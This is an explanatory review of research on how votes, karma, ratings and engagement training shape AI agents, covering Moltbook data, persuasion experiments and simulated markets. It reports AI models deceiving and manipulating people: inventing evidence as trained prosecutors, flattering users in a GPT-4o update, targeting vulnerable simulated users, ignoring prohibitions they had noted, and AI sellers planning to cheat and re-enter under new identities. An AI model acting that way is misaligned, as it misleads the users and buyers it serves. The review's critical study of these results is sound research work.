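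Zerhoudi and colleagues report that the best predictor of upvotes they found was the number of comments, with a correlation of 0.317. They suggest that early upvotes make a post more visible, which attracts comments and then more upvotes. De Marzo and colleagues found that upvotes on Moltbook grow more slowly than comments. Twice as many comments go with about 73% more upvotes, whereas on Reddit the two grow roughly in proportion. An agent could therefore start a long discussion and gain little karma from it.

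### Who holds the karma?

A few accounts hold nearly all of it. The usual measure of concentration is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one participant has everything. Zerhoudi and colleagues calculated it for three quantities but printed two sets of results, and do not explain the difference:

| What is unequally distributed | Figure in the main text | Figure in the accompanying chart |
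|---|---|---|
| Upvotes among posts | 0.776 | 0.779 |
| Upvotes among agents, adding up each agent's posts | 0.901 | 0.931 |
| Karma among agents | 0.966 | 0.935 |

The study's summary uses 0.935 for karma. Its 0.986 figure describes how unevenly posts are spread among submolts and doesn't measure votes. Whichever set of figures is right, karma is extremely concentrated. The median agent has 1 point, and the average is 29.

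An agent's karma is also almost uncorrelated with its total number of posts and comments (correlation 0.050). The account with the most karma has about 235,000 points but only four posts. No post in the data received more than 7,858 upvotes, so four posts could have earned it at most about 31,000 points. The top five accounts average ten posts and together hold 551,000 points, roughly a sixth of all karma in the dataset.

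Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that somebody gave these accounts their karma from outside the voting system, though some of it could have come from comments or from popular posts that have since disappeared. The highest karma total in the data of Feng and colleagues is about 14.6 million, more than three times the number of upvotes that Zerhoudi and colleagues counted on all posts and comments combined. At least the highest totals, therefore, cannot be a record of the votes in these data. This weakens the finding about high-karma agents in *MoltNet*, which assumes that their karma reflects rewards they received.

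### Six changes to the instructions

Zerhoudi and colleagues think Moltbook's instructions explain its agents' behaviour better than its votes do. OpenClaw runs routine tasks on a schedule called the heartbeat. For Moltbook's agents, these tasks include fetching the site's checklist (heartbeat.md) and following its steps. Agents may also have read two other files, which contain general guidance and rules, but they do not work through them on every visit.

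The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine had saved 41 copies of these files between 30 January and 5 March. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared the copies, found six changes, and measured activity in the week before and the week after each one. For the last change, they had only four days of data afterward.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | At most 100 comments a day, at least 20 seconds apart | No visible effect |
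| 5 February | Check the site every 30 minutes instead of every four hours | Share of posts receiving any comment fell from 90.1% to 32.0% |
| 8 February | New agents limited to 3 posts, 20 comments and 1 new community in their first 24 hours | First-day actions per new agent fell from 32.9 to 4.0 |
| 14 February | No cryptocurrency promotion in the general submolt | Cryptocurrency posts there fell from 24,055 to 4,167 a day |
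| 25 February | Puzzle to solve before a post becomes visible; looser rules on following others | Posts rose from 12,176 to 31,629 a day; share flagged as spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6% |
| About 1 March | New checklist: reply to activity on your own posts first, upvote what you enjoy, don't post merely because time has passed | Posts fell from 33,868 to 17,616 a day; share of comments with upvotes rose from 4.4% to 4.8% |

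Zerhoudi and colleagues report that hard constraints changed agents' behaviour immediately, while agents ignored softer guidance, such as advice to upvote good posts, until it became an explicit step in the checklist.

The figures support this lesson less well than they first appear to. After the limits on new agents were introduced, comments per new agent (total actions minus posts) fell from about 29 to 0.4, although the rules still allowed 20. Posts per new agent averaged 3.57, which is more than the limit of 3. The number of new agents nearly tripled, from 24,478 to 68,629, in the week that included the minting craze. Many of them had probably come to mint tokens and had no interest in commenting, with or without a limit.

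The evidence on the cryptocurrency promotion ban has a similar problem. Cryptocurrency posts in the general submolt fell by 83%, but their share of all posts there fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%. These figures imply that total posting in the submolt also fell by about 80%, so cryptocurrency posts would have fallen by about 80% even if the ban had done nothing and their share had stayed at 40.5%.

The puzzle was a hard constraint too, yet posting and spam both rose after the site introduced it. Zerhoudi and colleagues note that the site loosened its rules on following at the same time, so the effects of the two changes are difficult to separate. The share of posts waiting for verification rose from 28.7% to 66.8%, so the puzzle did hold up many posts.

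The evidence about upvoting is the weakest. After the new checklist told agents to upvote every post or comment they enjoyed, the share of comments with upvotes rose by 0.4 percentage points, but the share of posts with upvotes fell from 62.5% to 60.9%. If the new step had made agents vote much more, both should have risen. Agents also hadn't completely ignored the earlier advice, since nearly two thirds of posts were already getting upvotes the week before the change. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe this experiment as only partly resolved.

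The new checklist's largest effect may have been on posting, which fell by 48% after the site advised agents there not to post "just because it's been a while". The site had no technical limit to enforce this advice. Some of the fall might have happened anyway, since it followed a surge. Still, the result suggests that where an instruction appears matters more than whether the site can enforce it. Agents read the checklist at every visit, so even mild advice there has many chances to take effect.

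### How much of the activity came from people?

An agent may also post because its owner told it to. Ning Li used the heartbeat to try to measure how often this happens. An agent that posts by itself on a fixed schedule should leave similar gaps between its posts, while an owner who prompts it at odd moments makes the gaps irregular. Li divided the standard deviation of each agent's gaps by their average (the coefficient of variation), and classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous and agents above 1 as human-influenced.

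The data cover 226,938 posts by 55,932 agents over the site's first fourteen days. Only 9,838 agents had written the five posts needed to be classified. Of these, 15.3% counted as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as unclear. The first version of Li's paper, dated five days earlier, reported an autonomous share of 26.5% and a human-influenced share of 36.8%. Li then lengthened the period, raised the minimum number of posts from three to five, and stopped counting comments.

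Results that vary this much raise doubts about what the method detects. Gaps between posts can be irregular for reasons other than human influence. The site was offline for 44 hours in early February, for example. Suppose an agent wrote thirty posts exactly four hours apart, except for one 44-hour gap. If the calculation includes that gap, the agent's coefficient is about 1.36, and it counts as human-influenced although no human intervened. The change from four-hour to half-hour checks on 5 February would also make a regular agent look irregular. When Li used shorter windows after the site came back online, the autonomous share was 47.9% and then 39.3%, far above the 15.3% for the whole fortnight.

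Irregular timing can even be a sign of automation. Zerhoudi and colleagues found irregular gaps in the activity of 99 of the 100 most active agents still posting near the end of their data. Many acted in bursts, often with less than a second between actions, which no person could manage by hand. Someone must have written and started those scripts, but that is a different kind of human influence from prompting each post.

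Li relies mainly on the shutdown to validate the method. The site cancelled every agent's login credentials, so an owner had to act before an agent could return. In the first six hours after the site reopened, 87.7% of the agents that posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li takes this to confirm that people were behind the irregular agents. But elsewhere in the paper, Li attributes the high autonomous share of 3–6 February to scheduled agents resuming before their owners returned, which seems incompatible with the first account.

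Li's evidence about individual episodes is more persuasive. Four accounts wrote 32.4% of the comments in the first part of the data, almost all of them on 5 February. When two or more of these accounts commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. The most likely explanation is a single operator running a script, although the comments varied more than Li expected from one source. Li also traced six themes that made Moltbook famous, including AI consciousness and the lobster religion, to the first accounts to post about them. None came from a clearly autonomous account, and three came from accounts with irregular timing.

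These findings show that owners could fill the site with comments and may have started some of its best-known stories, but they don't establish what share of ordinary posts were prompted by people. If that share was large, some apparent responses to karma may be decisions by owners who saw a post succeed and asked their agents for another.

### Experiments that show agents other agents' votes

Controlled experiments are easier to interpret than data from a live site because the researchers decide what each agent sees. Experiments that vary votes or similar signals suggest that agents pay attention to popularity when they are shown it.

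*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) describes a large experiment in which agents built on 13 different models chose among 48 unfamiliar songs. Some agents saw only the titles, in random order. Others also saw how many earlier agents had recommended each song, and the rest saw the songs ranked by those recommendations. Each model supplied one group of 1,440 agents without counts and sixteen separate groups of 720 with them, to test whether early recommendations led otherwise identical groups to favor different songs. As the title indicates, the study found that such groups are prone to herding, in which agents follow the choices of those before them.

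In *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, Usman and Williamson (2026) had twelve agents debate a question of platform policy for six rounds, writing short posts and voting on one another's. In one condition the agents saw only the topic. In another they saw five posts from the previous round, ranked by likes. The ranked feed made the agents' final posts slightly more alike in wording, by about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, with both the smaller and the larger models tested. The effect may have nothing to do with votes, because agents can pick up words from one another's posts whatever order the posts appear in. Usman and Williamson acknowledge this and propose adding a condition with an unranked feed.

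In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026), the researchers set the incentive in the prompt by telling a small model, Mistral 7B, that it was a social media user trying to maximise engagement. They then showed it a post, stated how many of the accounts it followed supported it, and asked whether it would share the post. They repeated each combination 200 times to measure how the answer depended on the number of supporters. This is a sound way to measure how a model with that goal reacts to popularity, but it cannot show whether a model would have the goal without being told to.

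None of these experiments tests whether an author changes what it posts after seeing the votes on its own earlier posts. A researcher could test this on a live site by giving extra upvotes to randomly chosen posts and tracking what their authors wrote next. Random choice would remove the main weakness of the *MoltNet* tests, because the rewarded posts would no longer differ from the others in timing or content.

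### Score, instructions or owner?

The best causal evidence from Moltbook concerns the owner's written instructions. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) put thirteen OpenClaw agents on the site for a week, with about 400 sessions each. They varied the file that describes an agent's personality, the model it runs on, or its operating rules, changing only one at a time. All the agents followed the same Moltbook checklist.

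The personality file made the most difference. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the model throughout, an agent told to speak rarely averaged 9 words per post or comment, and an agent designed to explain things averaged 261. An agent designed to argue used phrases that signal disagreement about ten times as frequently in its posts as the quiet one did. When Wilson and colleagues kept the default personality and changed the model, average length ranged only from 92 to 216 words. They tested one agent per setting, so small differences could be chance, but a 28-fold difference in length is unlikely to be. The prompt that started each session also reminded these agents to follow their personality files, which probably strengthened the effect.

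The evidence is therefore strongest for karma influencing agents through their instructions. Agents follow the text they are given, and the owner's file has a large effect even when the site's checklist stays the same. The evidence that the site's instructions matter is weaker, because other events coincided with most of the changes that Zerhoudi and colleagues studied. The better of the two field tests found no direct effect of karma on agents that nobody retrains.

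Karma could still influence agents that never look at it, if it matters to the people who write their instructions. Moltbook's home page shows social media accounts linked to recent agents alongside its karma leaderboard, according to Chen and colleagues. An owner who enjoys a high ranking may rewrite the agent's personality file to get more votes. Lai and colleagues asked owners in interviews whether they had changed how they guided their agents since joining, but nobody has measured how often a low score prompts such a change.

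## What happens when agents are optimised for sales, votes or engagement?

A score can shape an agent in three ways. The agent may read its score and adjust, though Moltbook's agents seem to do this little, if at all. The owner may try several versions of the agent and keep whichever scores best. A developer may train the underlying model on the score, which makes the kind of writing that scored well more common in everything the model produces.

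### Training on an audience's choices

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether training a model to win over an audience makes it less honest. The title is their name for competitive success gained at the cost of good behaviour. They gave two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same three writing tasks. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon descriptions of electronics products, short campaign speeches from congressional candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles, with the posts meant to get as many likes as possible. El and Zou also instructed the models in the prompts to stay faithful to the source. Each task had 1,024 source texts for training and another 1,024 for testing.

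Another model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, played the audience of twenty characters, some of them from films, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character read two competing messages, wrote down some thoughts about them and chose one.

El and Zou trained the models in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, the model writes two messages from the same source, the audience votes, and the model learns to imitate the winning message. Text feedback does the same but also trains the model to predict what each character in the audience thought of the messages.

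El and Zou checked for dishonesty by having a larger model, GPT-4o, answer a yes-or-no question about each message. For disinformation, GPT-4o checked whether the message contained numbers or statistics missing from the source. For sales, it checked whether the message promoted or excused conduct that would probably count as an unfair or deceptive trade practice. Other questions covered charged populist phrases such as "take back" and encouragement of unsafe or illegal acts.

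These tests are crude. A post that gave a death toll of 80 when the article said "at least 78" counted as disinformation, but an invented quotation with no numbers would not. El and Zou checked twenty messages per question by hand and mostly agreed with GPT-4o, although GPT-4o missed four of the ten messages they thought encouraged harm.

### What the headline figures mean

According to the study's summary, a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. A 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. On social media, a 7.5% increase in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour.

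The percentages for gains and harms are calculated differently. A gain of 6.3% means the trained model's pitch beat the untrained model's in 56.3% of contests, where 50% would be a tie. The harms are relative changes in the share of messages that GPT-4o flagged, and most of those shares were small to begin with.

The summary also combines results from different models. The 6.3% sales gain comes from Llama after rejection fine-tuning, which raised deceptive marketing by only 5.7%. The 4.9% gain in votes comes from Llama after text feedback, which raised disinformation by 26.2% and populist rhetoric by 8.5%. The table pairs each headline harm with the gain from the same trained model.

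| Headline harm | Model and training | Flagged before | Flagged after | Relative change | Same model's gain over 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive marketing | Llama, text feedback | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14.0% | 5.9 points |
| Election disinformation | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 5.70% | 6.97% | +22.3% | 2.4 points |
| Populist rhetoric | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 26.69% | 30.01% | +12.5% | 2.4 points |
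| Social media disinformation | Qwen, text feedback | 1.66% | 4.79% | +188.6% | 7.5 points |
| Encouragement of harm | Qwen, text feedback | 1.60% | 1.86% | +16.3% | 7.5 points |

The sales result is very weak. The 14.0% increase amounts to about three more flagged pitches in 1,024. GPT-4o judged each set of messages three times, and in two runs it flagged the same share of pitches, 2.54%, before and after training, so the whole increase comes from the other run. The rise in Qwen's social media disinformation, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49, is much more solid, with nearly the same result in every run.

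In one case, harm fell. Llama's rate of disinformation on social media dropped from 7.78% to 6.64% with rejection fine-tuning and to 5.53% with text feedback, even though its posts became more popular. In sales, Qwen's win rate rose by at most half a point, but its share of deceptive pitches rose from 0.91% to 1.43% with one method and 1.27% with the other. The figures don't show that the flagged messages were the ones that won.

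### Would a real audience reward the same things?

The simulated characters may have liked messages that real people would not. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town or the country. Training still made the messages more popular. Deceptive marketing and populist rhetoric rose again, by 18.0% and 19.3% on average, but election disinformation did not change on average and encouragement of harm fell by 5.7%. Social media disinformation rose in only one of the four combinations of model and training method. GPT-4o-mini simulated both audiences, so changing how the audience was described was enough to remove some of the effects.

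El and Zou also showed 38 people pairs of sales pitches written by Llama before and after training with text feedback. They chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% in the simulation. This is good evidence that the simulation predicts what appeals to people, but it doesn't show that people accept being misled, because the participants did not see the original product descriptions. In one example, a trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, and someone reading only the pitch could not have known that the product description never mentioned the material.

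A more basic limitation is that the audience chooses only once. It never receives the product and cannot avoid the seller next time, so the seller faces no threat of lost business. In the basic condition for honest trade, this is equivalent to cheated customers coming back at once. The experiment therefore applies best to scores that people or agents give on first reading, such as likes and karma. Ratings given after delivery might train a model to be more honest, and El and Zou acknowledge that real users could penalise invented claims.

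They also argue that simulated customers are a realistic audience if AI agents will do much of the buying. That is a fair point, but an agent shopping for its principal would have different instructions from a model playing Dorothy.

The effect of training on engagement also depends on what the audience engages with. On the all-agent site Chirper.ai, *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* found that 80% of the accounts that posted toxic material got slightly more engagement on their non-toxic posts. Training on engagement there would probably not make agents more toxic.

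### Larger models and real users

Real users have had a similar effect on a much larger model. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, which it began to withdraw three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also ended up "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". In a statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* adds that OpenAI had overtrained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, which weakened other training signals. Some testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but it did well in trials with users, and OpenAI launched it.

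Such trials can miss harm to a few people, because it would barely affect an average rating. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else.

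*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen versions of a model that Meta trained for engagement. The model plays characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta trained it mainly on the preferences of paid annotators, but also used signals such as whether users continued the conversation. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement in week-long trials. The largest increases were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in the amount of use per user.

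The exception was version 12. A reward model, which predicts what people will prefer, rated version 12's answers above the previous version's 70.7% of the time on prompts from real users, but usage among actual users fell by 2.9%. The developers had optimised for the reward model's scores beyond the point where they were reliable, and afterwards treated a win rate above 65% as a warning.

The share of replies that broke a character's instructions improved under this training, falling from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. But Nie and colleagues' response measures cover features such as tone, emojis and needless refusals, not deception or manipulation. The results therefore neither support nor contradict *Moloch's Bargain* on honesty, which would in any case be hard to define for a fictional character.

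### A stricter test, and some attempted fixes

The clearest follow-up, *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), had models act as prosecutors in historical cases from London's Old Bailey court. The prosecutor gets a fixed list of evidence, against which its claims can be checked. It has three turns to persuade a juror, played by a larger model, which states its probability of convicting after each turn. The prosecutor's reward in training is essentially the increase in that probability.

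Before training, Qwen3-8B moved a stubborn juror that started at 10% up by an average of 37 percentage points. After training, the average was 86 points. The number of invented pieces of evidence rose from about one per case to more than six. The trained models also invented more in two tasks they had not practised, selling a house viewing and giving nutrition advice. Honest tactics such as logical argument were also associated with larger changes of mind, so the models could have improved without lying, but the reward did not favour honest tactics.

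Wei and colleagues then tried several remedies:

- **Instructions.** Before training, a prompt that defined honest and dishonest tactics reduced the dishonest ones by 6% to 14%. The effect faded as training went on, and some models noted in their reasoning that a tactic was prohibited and then used it.
- **Honest examples.** Training the model first on clean arguments had a larger effect at the start, but it also faded.
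- **Better detection.** Models learned to recognise invented evidence almost perfectly, yet they used about as many dishonest tactics as before.
- **Penalties.** Each type of dishonest tactic cost the prosecutor as much reward as a 30-point change in the juror's probability. This cut dishonest tactics by more than half, but persuasion improved by only 26% to 27%.

Combining penalties with honest examples from a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini, gave the best results. Dishonest tactics fell by 72% for the smaller prosecutor and 60% for the larger one, while persuasion improved by 31% and 49%. Penalties worked better against pressure and threats than against distorted evidence. The same model served as both the juror and the detector of dishonest tactics, so the prosecutors may partly have learned what that detector misses.

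Not every experiment finds that rewarding success increases deception. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), the untrained model deceived in 51% of cases when honesty conflicted with its incentives. Rewarding it for outcomes produced no clear increase, and combining that reward with fine-tuning for honesty lowered the rate to 40%. The training may have been too limited in scale to produce a clear increase.

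*Agent Bazaar* (2026) describes a 9-billion-parameter model trained to behave well in simulated markets. It scored 0.79 on an index of market stability, integrity, welfare and profit, higher than any of the leading models tested. The index and the markets come from the same project as the model, so the score may not carry over to other settings. Larger models in the study did not reliably score better, so the problem may not be confined to small ones.

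### Keeping the versions that win

Selection can have similar effects without any training. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026), twenty agents answered arithmetic questions involving five-digit numbers. All ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their instructions. Each started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for any answer, right or wrong, but paid one unit for every token (a word or piece of a word) it wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, a new agent took its place, with instructions rewritten from those of one of the five most profitable agents.

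At first the agents wrote about 309 tokens per question and so lost about 209 units each time. After 25 rounds they wrote 160 tokens, and their accuracy at arithmetic had fallen from 37% to 10%. Careful working takes more tokens, so selecting for short answers also selected for wrong ones. The agents never learned the rules or saw their results.

Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a market that charged nothing for tokens but fined agents 500 units for each wrong answer, and accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. When they removed agents at random instead, accuracy went from 38% to 67%. That change was not statistically significant, but it suggests that rewriting the instructions did not itself cause the collapse. An owner who keeps the cheapest version of an agent may unknowingly cause a similar collapse, while one who selects for accuracy can get a much better agent.

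Owners can also let the agent revise its own instructions. Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, had six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, bid for contracts in fifty invented scenarios. The client, played by GPT-4o, saw only what the bidders said. Each agent then reviewed the session and rewrote its instructions once. When given no guidance on honesty, GPT-5 raised its win rate from 6% to 48%, and the share of its turns containing a deception rose from 64% to 78%.

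The extra deception probably does not explain the extra wins, since GPT-5 had already deceived the client in 94% of sessions before the revision. Agents told to favour honesty when revising also won often, and Gemini won every time. They deceived in fewer turns, about 40%. But by the study's count, Gemini and Kimi made 5.3 to 5.4 separate deceptive claims per session, compared with about 3.7 for agents without guidance. Ying and colleagues interpret this as greater rhetorical effort, but the measure is supposed to count falsehoods.

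### Would it help to stop ranking by engagement?

A platform cannot control how developers train their models, but it can change how it rewards engagement. *Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) tested this on a simulated site with 500 users, all played by GPT-4o-mini and based on respondents to an American election survey. The users could post, repost and follow one another over 10,000 steps. Each saw ten posts at a time, five from accounts they followed and five popular ones from other accounts.

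Attention on this site became very unequal, with Gini coefficients of 0.83 for followers and 0.94 for reposts. Users mostly followed members of their own party, and more partisan users attracted slightly more followers.

Showing the five outside posts in chronological order instead of by popularity reduced inequality the most. The two coefficients fell to 0.51 and 0.73, and the most-followed account had 56 followers on average instead of 203. But the parties remained just as separate, and the link between extreme views and influence grew stronger. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that extreme posts may stand out more in an unfiltered feed.

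They also tried promoting posts that scored well for empathy and reasoning. This weakened the advantage of partisan users and slightly increased following across party lines, but it concentrated attention on the few posts with high scores. Hiding repost and follower counts changed little. Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these problems can arise without a recommendation algorithm. But their standard feed favoured popular posts, so only the time-ordered version supports that claim, and inequality fell sharply in that version. The simulated users also never learned to write for reposts, so the experiment shows who gets attention under each feed but not how trained agents would adapt.

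Any ranking rule that replaces engagement will probably have a large effect of its own. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) gave 13,835 agents feeds of forty real Twitter posts. When two news posts replaced other posts at random positions, the agents liked, shared or otherwise engaged with news about 0.23 times per feed. When the same two posts appeared first and third, the figure was 1.62, seven times as high. Doubling the number of news posts without moving them to the top raised the figure from 0.23 to only 0.36.

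The results for adding news broadly matched those of an experiment on people, but that comparison did not cover moving news to the top. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini and read each feed in one go, so some of the effect may come from how that model reads a list. The effect would still matter on a site whose readers are language models, because posts placed first would collect more votes, and a developer who trained on those votes would be training partly on the platform's choice of order.

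## Do AI buyers use reputation to avoid dishonest sellers?

Even an accurate low score costs a seller money only if buyers go elsewhere because of it. In the earlier example of a seller that earns 10 per period, the threat of permanently losing every customer deterred thefts of up to 100. If only half the customers would leave, that limit falls to 55. People in the eBay experiment seemed to overlook one or two negative ratings, but an AI buyer could do better because it can read every score on a page in seconds.

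### One fraudster behind several accounts

The most direct test is the "Lemon Market" in *Agent Bazaar*, where twelve language-model agents offer used cars to twelve others over 50 rounds. A car's true quality is poor, fair, good or mint, and only the seller knows which. In each round, a buyer sees up to five randomly chosen listings, each with a description, a price and the seller's reputation score, and can buy at most one car. It also has a record of its last ten purchases and their quality. After each purchase, the buyer votes up, votes down or abstains, depending on how well the description matched the car. A seller's score is the share of upvotes among its last ten votes.

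One fraudster runs K of the twelve seller accounts. The fraudster uses all of them to sell poor cars advertised as better ones, and varies the writing style between accounts so that the listings don't look related. When an account's score falls below 0.3, the fraudster retires it and opens a new one, which starts at 0.8.

A mint car is worth $50,000 to a buyer and a poor one $5,000. A buyer that pays $42,500 gains $7,500 if the car is mint and loses $37,500 if it is poor, so one fraud cancels the gains from five honest purchases.

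The researchers tested 0, 3, 6 and 9 fraudulent accounts. Gemini 3 Flash played all the sellers, and Gemini, Claude Sonnet or GPT models played the buyers. With three fraudulent accounts, the fraudster took less than 5% of revenue whichever model played the buyers. With nine, the fraudster took 10–17%, and the Claude and GPT buyers let more fraud through than Gemini did. Trade also shrank, from about ten bids per round with three fraudulent accounts to about six with nine.

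The buyers did much better than chance. At K = 9, three quarters of the accounts were fraudulent, so buyers choosing at random would have made most of their purchases from the fraudster. Some of the fall in trade was sensible, because a buyer who sees no honest seller should buy nothing. If each account has one listing, this will happen about 16% of the time to a buyer shown five of the twelve. That alone would reduce ten bids to about eight.

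By the end, honest sellers had scores close to 1, while the fraudulent accounts had fallen to between 0.4 and 0.5. The researchers conclude that buyers did not use this gap systematically. Once the scores had separated, a buyer that dealt only with sellers scoring above 0.9 would have avoided most of the fraud.

It is less clear how much the scores helped, because buyers could also have avoided fraud by comparing prices and descriptions. The researchers ran the same markets with scores hidden, but they published only the results with visible scores. The unpublished results would help settle the question.

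### How a generous starting score helps the fraudster

An account about to be retired has a score below 0.3, and its replacement starts at 0.8, so the new account looks more like an honest seller than like the old one. Buyers see the score but not the number of votes behind it, so they can't tell a newcomer from a seller with eight upvotes out of ten.

Suppose the starting score counts as eight upvotes and two downvotes, and the upvotes drop out of the ten-vote window first. The account then falls below 0.3 only at its sixth downvote. If every victim pays $42,500 and downvotes the account, the fraudster collects $255,000 before it has to replace the account, and a new account is free.

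This weakness follows from Friedman and Resnick's argument that newcomers must fare worse than veterans. The platform could start new accounts at a lower score, or show how many votes each score is based on. Either change would help buyers, but honest newcomers would lose some of their first sales, and the experiment did not measure that loss.

The researchers programmed this fraudster to switch accounts, but other AI sellers may think of this themselves. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) probed AI sellers in a market that relied on reputation alone for signs that they intended to cheat. It detected plans to return under a new identity in 63% of cases. Every seller planned to cheat near the end of the game, when a bad rating could no longer hurt it. Such plans may not match what the sellers would do.

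### Warning and training the buyers

*Agent Bazaar* also tested a more cautious buyer prompt. It included the usual price range for each level of quality and a warning that some sellers misdescribe their cars. It instructed the buyer to weigh the description, the score and its own past purchases, and to wait if nothing looked like good value. With Gemini buyers and K = 6, this prompt cut the fraudster's share of revenue by about 30%, while trade stayed at a similar level. The buyers went from heavy losses to roughly breaking even, so they still gained almost nothing from a market in which half the sellers were honest.

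The researchers then trained a buyer built on the 9-billion-parameter model Qwen 3.5, using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more of a chosen reward. The buyer traded alongside eleven untrained buyers, and its reward depended on detecting fraudulent accounts, buying at good prices and keeping the market healthy. As it improved, the researchers raised the number of fraudulent accounts from three to about seven.

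The detection rate rose from 88% to 92% during training, but the trained buyer still bought from fraudulent accounts at a rate of 11%. The four-point gain is small and could be noise, since detection ranged from 87% to 95% during training. More encouragingly, detection stayed high as the market became harder. But the buyer's rate of purchases from honest sellers was only 17–33%, which suggests that it avoided some fraud by buying little.

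The comparisons between markets use three runs per condition, so small differences between the buyer models may be due to chance. The researchers reported the effect of the cautious prompt for only one buyer model and one value of K.

In the project's other experiment, five AI firms sold identical goods for a simulated year. Firms running on Gemini 3 Flash undercut one another's prices and 87% went bankrupt, compared with none of the firms running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Letting customers compare more prices made bankruptcy more common.

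### How much does a rating count?

In an online shop, price, labels and position on the page can influence a buyer's choice along with the seller's score. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) measured each influence in a mock shop. Its pages showed eight products in two rows of four, taken from Amazon listings for items such as toothpaste and fitness watches. The researchers shuffled the positions and randomly varied prices, ratings, review counts and labels, then asked Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose a product that would suit a typical person.

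They fitted a standard model of choice called a conditional logit. Each product j has a value U(j), to which its price, rating and other features contribute, and the agent chooses it with probability

exp(U(j)) / [exp(U(1)) + … + exp(U(8))].

For Claude, an extra star adds about 4.9 to this value, so an extra tenth of a star multiplies the odds of a purchase by exp(0.49), or about 1.63. This would raise a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to 15.4%. The table shows how other changes would affect a product that starts at 10%. The figures for review counts and rows follow from the study's published coefficients.

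| Change to a product chosen 10% of the time | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Twice as many reviews | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
| Top row instead of bottom row | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |
| "Overall Pick" label from the shop | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

AI buyers respond to ratings. When GPT-4.1 was the buyer, a seller rated a tenth of a star higher could charge 67% more without losing sales. With Claude, the seller could charge about a third more, and with Gemini about a quarter more. This gives honest sellers a strong incentive to protect their ratings, but the same incentive encourages dishonest sellers to fake theirs.

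Position can still outweigh reputation. For Claude, a place in the top row is worth as much as a quarter of a star, so it would favor a seller with 4.4 stars in the top row over an otherwise identical one with 4.6 stars directly below it. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. The bias also remained when the agents received a plain ranked list instead of a picture of the page, so a platform can't remove it by giving them a text version of the shop.

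The agents sometimes overlooked small differences in ratings. When one product was rated 0.1 higher than otherwise identical alternatives, Claude Sonnet 4 chose a different one in 28.7% of trials and GPT-4.1 did so in about 15%. The agents made far fewer mistakes when the gap was larger.

### When sellers vouch for themselves

Sellers can also use product descriptions to claim that they are popular. A careful buyer would give these claims less weight than a platform's ratings, because a dishonest seller can make them too.

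Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how much such claims are worth. They showed a model two products with the same price, rating and specifications, and added one sentence to the description of one of them. They then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. The largest premiums that GPT-4o accepted for headphones were:

- 12.9% for "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers"
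- 21.4% for a similar claim with 100,000 customers
- 19.8% for a recommendation by audio experts
- 1.6% for a claim that only a few were left in stock

The recommendation by audio experts was worth only 1.9% on a coffee machine. GPT-4o's choices therefore depended on whether the experts' field was relevant, but it had no way to check that the experts existed.

Claude Sonnet accepted premiums of just 1.8%, 8.0% and 1.6% for the first three claims. It reacted sharply to any difference in price, but at equal prices it still tended to choose the product with the experts' recommendation, so the low premiums don't mean that it treated the claims as false. Buecheler and colleagues therefore warn against using these premiums to rank models by how easily they are persuaded.

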